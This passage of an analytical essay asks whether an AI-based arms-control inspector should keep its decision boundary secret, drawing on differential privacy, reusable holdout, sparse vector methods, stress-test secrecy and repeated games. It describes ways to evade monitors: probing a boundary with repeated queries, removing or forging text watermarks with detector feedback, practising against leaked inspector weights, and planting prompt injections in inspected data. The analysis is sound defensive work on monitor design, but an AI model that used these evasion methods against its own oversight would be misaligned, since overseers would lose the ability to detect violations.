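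Zheng and colleagues' definition covers only two verdicts at a time, although they say the protection holds no matter how many queries a party makes. At a reversal rate of 46.5%, the majority verdict on 1,000 different cases from the same side of the boundary is right about 99% of the time. Storing answers doesn't prevent this, because the party never repeats a case.

The formula also assumes that, before seeing any answers, the party considers either verdict equally likely to be the true one in every case. The later version states that the attacker has no prior information about the boundary. But an inspected party has read the agreed rule and knows that two almost identical jobs will nearly always get the same verdict.

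*Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* suggests adding more noise as a monitor estimates that the party has learned more. In a long treaty, this would make verdicts least reliable for the parties with the longest records, including honest ones. It also wouldn't stop a cheat from staying just outside the zone. With a threshold of 130 and a zone of ten units on either side, 120 units would always pass, despite being 20 over the limit.

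### Answers that stay accurate

A more suitable guarantee is that answers stay accurate even if a party bases each question on earlier answers. The other side could then trust a "no violation" verdict as much after a thousand inspections as after the first.

Dwork and colleagues developed such a guarantee for the overfitting problem described earlier, in which analysts keep testing ideas on the same reserved data, or holdout. An inspector would face the same problem if a company wrote its own software for detecting prohibited jobs and the inspector scored each version on secret test cases. The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues call Thresholdout, works as follows:

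1. The company submits a version of its software.
2. The inspector calculates its score on a public set of cases and on the secret set.
3. If the two scores agree to within a slightly random tolerance, the inspector returns the public score, which the company could have calculated itself.
4. If they disagree, the inspector returns the secret score with added noise and charges the answer to a limited budget.

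Differential privacy explains why this works, with a single secret case as the protected unit. If the whole exchange has a privacy loss of ε, replacing one secret case with a new one from the same population changes the probability that the company arrives at any particular version of its software by a factor of at most e^ε. The expected score on the secret cases is therefore at most e^ε times the expected score on new cases. At ε = 0.1, software that averages 50% correct on new cases can average at most about 55% on the secret ones.

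This protection has a limit. Hardt and Ullman proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptively chosen statistical questions from n records. Steinke and Ullman later lowered the limit to about n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of "bad" hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size.

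These limits matter less for an inspector than for a website that scores thousands of submissions. Ignoring constant factors, 100 secret cases would allow 10,000 questions, which would take 192 years to ask at one a week.

The more serious difficulty for an inspector is that accuracy and secrecy can conflict. The reusable holdout prevents a party from exploiting chance features of the secret cases chosen. But if the population of cases leaves out computing rented abroad, the holdout still gives an accurate score for that population to software that ignores such computing. Similarly, if an inspector has a gap, accurate verdicts help a party find it.

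### Protecting the inspector's random choices

A streaming algorithm processes a long sequence of data and keeps only a small summary, often a random sample. Its usual accuracy guarantee assumes that nobody adjusts later data in response to earlier answers. The state that tested its machines in blocks violates this assumption.

*Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020) restores accuracy by applying differential privacy to the algorithm's internal randomness. The data in the stream are not protected and don't need to be, since the party supplied them. The method runs many copies of the algorithm with independent random choices and releases a noisy combination of their answers, such as a median, so that each copy's choices have little effect on what the party sees. By the square-root rule for composition, protecting a hundred times as many answers takes roughly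 ten times as many copies.

For the 1,000 machines, an inspector could keep 100 separate samples of ten machines. It would count the samples that contain a violation, add noise to the count and report "violation" if the result exceeds a threshold. Changing one sample alters the count by at most one. But the 100 samples would include about 63% of the machines, and the inspector would have to check all of these every time. Drawing ten new machines for each inspection requires far fewer checks and hides the next sample completely. Keeping many samples is useful mainly if the selection has to stay fixed, for example because sensors are expensive to install.

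*A Framework for Adversarial Streaming via Differential Privacy and Difference Estimators* (Attias, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) combines the method, which it credits to Hassidim and colleagues, with another by Woodruff and Zhou to get the advantages of both. However, better design can't always remove the disadvantages of robustness. According to *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026), researchers have proved that the ordinary streaming model and the robust one differ in what they can achieve.

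### Paying only for violations

The sparse vector technique charges the privacy budget only for answers above a threshold. If "above" means "violation", it seems ideal for an inspector that rarely reports one. Its basic form, called AboveThreshold, works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the threshold and keep the result secret.
2. For each question, calculate a score from the private data and add new noise to it.
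3. If the noisy score is below the noisy threshold, answer "below" and continue.
4. If the noisy score reaches the noisy threshold, answer "above" and stop.

After an "above" answer, the method draws new noise for the threshold and starts again. It stops permanently after c such answers. *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings* (2016) explains that ordinary composition would count a privacy loss of ε for every question, while a finer analysis shows that each run has a total privacy loss of only ε, however many "below" answers it gives. The privacy loss for the whole series is therefore at most c · ε.

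One adjustment to the threshold's noise covers all the "below" answers. Suppose that changing one private record alters any score by at most 1. If the noisy threshold had been 1 higher, every score that was below it would still be below it after the change. For the final answer to remain "above", the noise on that score would have to be up to 2 higher. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, whose scale parameter sets its spread. With a scale of 2/ε for the threshold and 4/ε for the scores, each adjustment changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Together they change it by a factor of at most e^ε, regardless of the number of "below" answers.

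Privacy proofs for the sparse vector technique are easy to get wrong. *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) reports that people believed at least six variants were private, but four later turned out to have mistakes in their proofs. *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (Chen and Machanavajjhala, 2015) shows that a family of variants whose privacy loss supposedly did not depend on the number of "above" answers does not satisfy ε-differential privacy for any finite ε.

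*Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) includes a computer-checked proof, but only for questions fixed in advance. *On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (2026) describes the setting an inspector needs, in which the party may choose each question and threshold based on earlier answers, and at most c answers are positive.

In theory, the sparse vector technique greatly reduces an inspector's total privacy loss. Over ten years of weekly inspections, a loss of 0.1 for every verdict adds up to 52, while the same loss for at most three violations adds up to no more than 0.3. The earlier count of transcripts already limits what such a series of verdicts can reveal to about 24 bits without any noise, but it allows all 24 bits to concern a single private record, which the sparse vector technique prevents.

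Whether the saving is real depends on what the score measures. Suppose an inspector has a secret collection of example violations and scores each job by the number of examples it resembles. Adding or removing one example changes the score by at most 1, as the technique requires. At ε = 0.1, the technique adds noise with a scale of 40 to each score. Over 520 inspections, this noise should raise about one score by more than 220. The inspector can therefore avoid false alarms only if lawful jobs score hundreds of matches below the threshold, which requires a collection of at least hundreds of examples and probably thousands. At ε = 1, the 220 falls to 22, but the total ε for three violations is then 3.

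The technique works badly if the secret is the position of a single threshold. In the 64-threshold example, moving the threshold by one unit changes a score's excess over it by one unit. The lowest and highest thresholds are 63 units apart, so to hide which of the two is in use with a privacy loss of 1 per violation, the inspector must limit the loss to 1/63 per unit. The noise then has a scale of 126 units for the threshold and 252 for each score.

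With a true threshold of 130, the inspector would flag a lawful 100 units 46% of the time and pass 430 units 19% of the time. A law-abiding state would use up a budget of three violations in about nine weeks on average. Drawing a new random threshold for each inspection avoids both kinds of error.

The parties need a replacement inspector, with a new collection of secret examples, ready for when the budget runs out. A state could use up the budget deliberately by committing three minor violations before a major one. False alarms also count against the budget, so c has to allow for them as well as for real violations.

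### Noise in a watermark detector

The closest published test of differential privacy on a detector that people can query involves text watermarks. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model adds to its text, usually by slightly favouring certain words according to a secret key. A detector with the key measures how strongly a text shows the pattern. If anyone can use the detector, an attacker can edit a watermarked text until it no longer flags it (removal), or edit an unwatermarked text until it does (spoofing).

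Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, studied a detector that returns a score. Their attackers built a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, trying several candidates and keeping those that moved the score the way they wanted. On one common watermark, spoofing worked for 98% of texts with about three queries per token, or roughly 590 for a 200-token text. Removal worked for every text with about 2.4 queries per token.

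Pang and colleagues added noise to the score as a defence. The differential privacy guarantee limits how much a party can learn by replacing a single token of the submitted text. This makes step-by-step searching harder, but it doesn't hide the secret key. They calculate the noise from the text and a second secret key, so the same text always gets the same noise. This would suit an inspector without memory, which, unlike Zheng and colleagues' system, can't store past answers.

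With the best setting, the detector's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 97.2%, and the spoofing success rate fell to zero. But the attackers did not adapt their procedure to the noise. Pang and colleagues say that an attacker could replace several tokens at once to produce larger changes in the score, although this would take many more queries. They also found the defence less effective against removal, because even nearly random edits can weaken a watermark.

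Returning only a verdict already removes most of the feedback that these attackers used. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) compares attackers who had no access to a detector, who saw its verdicts, or who saw a score for every token. The table shows their success rates on one type of watermark.

| Attack | No detector | Verdicts only | Score for every token |
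|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by editing 10% of words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by editing 10% of words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

Verdicts were almost useless for forgery (also called spoofing), because an ordinary text is so far from the boundary that small edits leave the verdict unchanged. In removal, the attacker used verdicts to decide when to stop, trying increasingly free paraphrases and keeping the first one that passed. This also changed the text less than rephrasing it blindly.

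An inspected party wants the inspector to pass conduct that it should flag, which corresponds to removal. The most encouraging results, on spoofing and forgery, are therefore the least relevant to an inspector. Removal also succeeded in 70% of cases without using a detector, so hiding the detector's judgement would not have prevented most removals.

Milis and colleagues propose splitting the watermark between two keys instead of adding noise. The public detector uses one key, while the provider privately checks both. An attacker who works against the public detector weakens one half of the pattern more than the other, and a second test checks for this imbalance.

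The attackers in the experiment could edit up to 20% of the words and see the public half's score for every token. Those who stopped slightly past the public boundary evaded the public detector 99.9% of the time but the full check 8.8% of the time. Those who went far past it evaded the full check 99.3% of the time, but the imbalance test caught almost all of them. The most successful attackers stopped between these two points and evaded both the full check and the imbalance test 30.7% of the time, compared with 25.6% for attackers without access to any detector.

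An inspector could use the same design by applying two secret tests and telling the inspected party only the first verdict. A party that adjusted its conduct until it barely passed the first test might still fail the second. However, the other side could not act openly on the second verdict without revealing it, and the design would not help if both tests had the same gap.

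## Whether the boundary should be secret at all

Coarse verdicts, query budgets and random errors all help keep the inspected party from learning the boundary. The parties could instead publish the boundary, along with the model and prompt behind it, so that verdicts would reveal nothing new about it. Whether this would make an agreement safer depends on how both cheats and everyone else would use the published boundary.

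### What a cheat gains from publication

Anyone who knows an inspector's mistakes can exploit them, and bank regulators have long argued about the same problem. Their stress tests estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, which helps determine how much capital it must hold. A bank that knows the regulator's model can buy assets whose risks the model misses. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), banks are also better than the regulator at identifying and measuring risk, so they are in a good position to find such assets.

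The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two US mortgage companies, had to publish its stress-test model in full. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* recounts that the tests began in 2002 and never exposed the companies' massive shortage of capital. It presents the case as an example of gaming, but the researchers it quotes suggest that the duty to publish may have been one reason the regulator left the model unchanged. A secret inspector could also become outdated if both parties had to approve every update.

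Secrecy also deters violations near the threshold. In the earlier payoff example, the state complies only as long as it doesn't know the threshold. But it can find a fixed threshold with six weekly verdicts, so secrecy may delay the cheating by only six weeks.

Publishing an inspector's mistakes also has a political downside. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that a state could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The technique was real but hard to carry out, but opponents of a complete test ban assumed it would work as well as possible and argued that nobody could verify a ban. A published list of an AI inspector's mistakes would give opponents of an AI treaty a similar argument, even if most of the mistakes were useless to a cheater in practice.

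### What secrecy costs everyone else

Uncertainty about the boundary deters lawful conduct too. Take the earlier variant in which the inspector may be too strict, with a threshold equally likely to be any whole number from 37 to 164. The state gains one point for each unit of computing that passes and loses 64 points for a "violation" verdict. If it runs x units, for any x from 36 to 164, its expected payoff is

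x − (x + 64)(x − 36)/128.

This is highest at 50 units, so the state gives up half the computing the treaty allows. If the designers announced a threshold of 90, the state could safely run 89 units. With an announced threshold of 130, it could safely run 129, which would break the treaty.

A partial announcement avoids both problems in this example. The designers could guarantee a pass for everything up to 100 units and keep the rest of the boundary secret. The state then does best to run exactly 100 units.

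Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, find a similar trade-off for banks. If the regulator reveals its model, banks game the test. If it keeps the model secret, banks may invest too little in socially desirable assets for fear of failing. The regulator can solve this underinvestment by making the test easier. But some disclosure may still be better, for example if banks have a high appetite for risk or if a shortage of capital does little harm.

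Publication also lets honest parties and outside researchers look for gaps. In February 2026, the US Federal Reserve postponed new capital requirements until it had received public comments on its stress-test models, so that it could correct any deficiencies the comments revealed (Federal Reserve, 2026). On 30 September, it finalized changes to make the test more transparent (Federal Reserve, 2026). It will now ask for comments on the scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Michael Barr, the only dissenter in the board's 6–1 vote, warned that the banks' resilience would suffer and that the test would lack credibility (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*).

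The new rules are too recent to settle the argument. For an inspector, much depends on who finds a gap first. If honest searchers find gaps at a steady rate h and a cheat at a steady rate c, the honest searchers find a gap first with probability h/(h + c). Publishing the boundary raises this probability only if it increases h by a larger factor than c. The parties also have to agree on a repair before the cheat finds the gap, and reaching agreement under a treaty may take a long time.

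### Which secrets are easy to replace

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the system fell into enemy hands. Cryptographers now state Kerckhoffs's principle as the rule that a system should be secure when everything about it except the key is public. Designs leak through theft, defectors and captured equipment, and replacing one takes years, whereas a key is short and its users can change it whenever they suspect a leak.

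A gap in what the inspector detects works poorly as a secret key, because the designers did not choose it and may not know it exists, so they cannot change it on a schedule. A retrained inspector may have the same gap, and every verdict on a violation may help to reveal it. Randomly drawing a new threshold or sample of machines for each inspection is much better, because the parties can publish the whole procedure and still keep the next draw secret.

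The principle gives designers a reason to test an inspector against opponents who have a complete copy of it. If the inspector fails that test, its security depends on a secret that may already have leaked. But the principle doesn't imply that publishing a weak inspector makes it strong. Cryptographers can safely publish their designs because some ciphers withstand attack by people who know exactly how they work, and nobody has shown this for an inspector built on a language model.

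### The dispute over open weights

*Auditor in a box* requires a model "open enough for both sides to examine". Otherwise, a state would have little reason to believe a "no violation" verdict on its rival, since the rival might have trained the model to overlook certain records. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, makes a similar demand of any software that runs in sealed hardware. Users need to know what the code does as well as which code ran, so every part of it should come from something the public can audit.

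If the inspected party has the inspector's weights, it can practise on its own copy. One reader of the auditor proposal therefore asked for a version with undisclosed weights, which would be much harder to attack. The reader thought it might be enough for one party, such as a regulator, to trust the model. A dishonest model could still leak secrets through its verdicts, but only a few bits. In a related online discussion, a sceptic argued that a state would know how the developers had trained the inspector and would probably have its weights too, because it would be unlikely to agree to inspections by a model it had no reason to trust.

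An undisclosed model might also be more capable. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which gives their owners a strong reason to guard the weights. Requiring an open inspector would exclude these models.

*Auditor in a box* offers two compromises. In one, the parties approve several models and the sealed environment picks one at random for each run, so a party that wants to be sure of passing has to fool all of them. A disguise that fools three out of five models has a 60% chance of passing one inspection but only a 0.6% chance of passing ten in a row. A disguise that exploits a weakness shared by all five would still pass every time.

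In the other compromise, each side puts its own secret filter in front of the model to catch prompt injections, which are instructions planted in the data to manipulate the model. The filters can only read the data and can return only a small amount of information. Each side needs to trust only its own filter, and neither can practise attacks on the other's.

The parties could extend this idea to the whole inspector, because the need for trust depends on whose records the model reads. Suppose each state supplies a secret model to inspect the other. Neither has to worry that its rival has built a back door into the model that reads the rival's records, but both remain exposed to false accusations and to the one bit of information that every verdict reveals. The parties could use an open model to decide appeals against the accusations. A state could still use accusations to harass its rival,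 but an accusation would no longer stand solely on the verdict of a model that only one side can examine.

Some companies already accept tests they can't see. In August 2026, Google DeepMind took part in a pilot with AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI, and its staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) also describes an Illinois law that will require the largest AI developers to commission independent audits from 2028. A company under such a law must accept an audit even if it dislikes the method, but a state can refuse, so a treaty inspector needs a design that both sides can accept in advance.

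### How long a secret lasts in use

Between 1965 and 1968, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked on the dynamics of arms control negotiations under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Their papers, collected in Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, study what someone with private knowledge should do when acting on that knowledge reveals it to the other side. *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) describes this as a choice between a short-term gain and a lasting advantage.

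Renault (2018), in an encyclopedia entry also called *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives a small example with two possible states of the world, a and b:

Gᵃ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]  Gᵇ = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

A fair coin toss determines which of the two matrices is used for the whole game. Only the first player learns which one it is. In each round, the first player picks a row and the second simultaneously picks a column, and the second pays the first the number where the row and column meet. Both players then see the row and column, but the second does not see the payment.

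In a version with an inspector, a state can hide a violation with disguise A or B, and the inspector can recognise only one of them. The rows are the inspector's choice to search for A or B, and the columns are the state's choice of disguise. The inspector scores a point when the state uses the disguise that the inspector can recognise and the inspector searches for it.

In a single round, the inspector should search for the disguise it can recognise. Whichever disguise the state uses has an even chance of being that one, so the inspector expects half a point. But the search reveals which disguise the inspector can recognise, so from then on the state uses the other one and the inspector scores nothing.

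The inspector can instead ignore what it knows and toss a coin each time to decide what to search for. The state then learns nothing from the searches. Both players are in effect playing the average of the two matrices,

[[1/2, 0], [0, 1/2]],

which gives the inspector 1/4 of a point per round for as long as the game lasts. After two rounds, this has earned as much as using the secret at once, and after three it has earned more. If the inspector knows when the game will end, it can do slightly better by tossing a coin until the last round and using its knowledge then.

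The general theorem covers any finite number of possible states. Let pᵏ be the probability of state k and Gᵏ its payoff matrix. Let u(p) be the value of a round in which the informed player ignores its knowledge, so that both play the average matrix Σ pᵏGᵏ. Let cav u be the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. If v_T(p) is the average payoff per round that the informed player can secure over T rounds, then

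cav u(p) ≤ v_T(p) ≤ cav u(p) + (M/√T) · Σ √(pᵏ(1 − pᵏ)),

where M is the largest payoff in absolute size. As T grows, v_T(p) approaches cav u(p). In words, the informed player can do no better in the long run than to reveal a well-chosen part of its knowledge at the start and then act as if it knew nothing more.

The proof tracks what the uninformed player believes. These beliefs change only when the informed player's actions depend on the secret, and their total expected change has a fixed limit. So in almost every round of a long game, the informed player must ignore whatever it knows but has not yet revealed.

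In the example, u(p) = p(1 − p), where p is the probability of state a. This function is concave, so the inspector should reveal nothing, and the inspector's long-run payoff at even odds is 1/4. By the theorem, its average payoff over ten years of weekly rounds is at most 0.29.

Other games have different answers. In another of Renault's examples, the matrices are

Gᵃ = [[4, 0, 2], [4, 0, −2]]  Gᵇ = [[0, 4, −2], [0, 4, 2]]

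The informed player can secure a long-run payoff of 0 by revealing everything or revealing nothing, but it can secure 1 by giving a hint. It chooses the top row with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b, then repeats the chosen row forever. The other player becomes 75% sure of the state but never learns more.

An inspector differs from this model most in what the other side sees. In the model, the uninformed player sees actions but not payoffs. A party facing an answer-only inspector may not see what the inspector searched for, but it does see the verdict, which reveals the inspector's payoff. The state in the first example can therefore use disguise A until the inspector catches it, then use B forever. The inspector catches the state at most once if it can recognise A, and never if it can't. The expected total number of detections is then at most one half, however long the treaty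 lasts, and the inspector can no longer protect its secret by tossing a coin.

| What the state sees each week | Detections expected in 52 weeks of constant violations |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the year ends | 26 |
| The inspector's searches, but not the verdicts | Between 13 and 20 |
| The verdicts | 0.5 |

Delayed verdicts are valuable here because the inspector can use its secret all year without revealing it. But a state that violates a treaty for a year before anyone finds out may already have got what it wanted.

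The model also assumes that the secret never changes. If the inspector's ability to recognise each disguise changed at random every week, its searches would reveal nothing about the following week, and it would average half a detection a week. Designers can easily redraw a random threshold every week, but they can't easily do the same with a language model's blind spot.

Finally, the model is zero-sum, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. But a state that intends to comply also gains from an accurate inspector, and a false alarm hurts both sides. The theorem therefore applies to the inspector's contest with a state determined to cheat, not to the honest state that gave up half of its lawful computing.

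### Announcing where the inspector will look

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asks when an authority should announce what it will check. Suppose the police can patrol 10 of 100 stretches of road. If they announce which 10, drivers slow down there and speed on the other 90. If they keep the locations secret, speeding carries a 10% chance of a fine on every stretch, which deters drivers either everywhere or nowhere.

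The better choice depends on the size of the fine. If it is 12 times what a driver gains from speeding on one stretch, the expected fine is 1.2 times the gain and secrecy deters speeding on the whole road. If it is only 6 times the gain, the expected fine is 0.6 times the gain and secrecy deters no speeding. The police could also announce that all ten patrols will be somewhere on the first 50 stretches, which would double the chance of a fine there to 20%.

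| Fine, as a multiple of the gain | Stretches without speeding if the police announce nothing | If they announce which half | If they announce the exact stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 12 | 100 | 50 | 10 |

Lazear, who is mainly interested in schools, concludes that incentives should be concentrated for people who find it hard to act. Students who find learning hard should be told exactly what the test will require, while a vaguer standard works better for more able students. In *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) find that concentrating enforcement in time can also work, with occasional periods of unusually heavy policing.

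For an inspector that can't examine every site, the argument favours secrecy if penalties are large compared with the gains from cheating. If penalties are relatively small, it favours announcing a shorter list of sites and picking among them at random. But the argument is about which sites an accurate inspector examines. A gap is like a stretch of road that the police never patrol. Announcing it can't deter anyone there, and keeping it secret deters drivers only until they notice that nobody is ever fined there.

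### What to publish and what to hide

If a rule sets a sharp limit that the inspector can measure, such as 100 units of computing, the designers should publish the boundary, because with an accurate inspector there is no gap between the limit and the boundary to hide. If measurement errors force them to allow some leeway, they can use random thresholds and publish the range.

A ban on "military" training runs requires judgement, and any model that applies it will have gaps that its designers don't know about. Publishing the rule, the reasons for it and a large set of decided examples would help honest parties avoid false alarms. The weights and the test cases are harder to publish safely, because a party that had both could practise against the model for as long as it liked. Daley suggests giving sensitive tests to a panel that has security clearance or is trusted by both sides. The panel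 would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. He admits that this achieves little if the parties don't trust the panel. The panel could also search for gaps before the treaty begins, when repairs are easier to agree on. Any remaining secrecy gives time to make those repairs, and how much depends on the number of verdicts a party receives.

For some violations, such as training a system that could help build a biological weapon, even one success may be too many. Long-run averages don't matter when a party needs to pass inspection only once. The inspector then has no reason to save its secret information for later rounds, so it should use all of it immediately, even if the verdict reveals it.

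Random checks are also a weak deterrent when so much is at stake. If a state would gain 50 times as much from a successful violation as it would lose from the largest possible penalty, the inspector has to catch more than 98% of attempts to deter it. The inspector would have to examine nearly every site, so there would be almost nothing to hide about where it looks. And in the example with two disguises, even an inspector that immediately uses its secret misses half of all first attempts. The parties would therefore need safeguards that work without a verdict, such as a limit on how many advanced chips any one site may hold.
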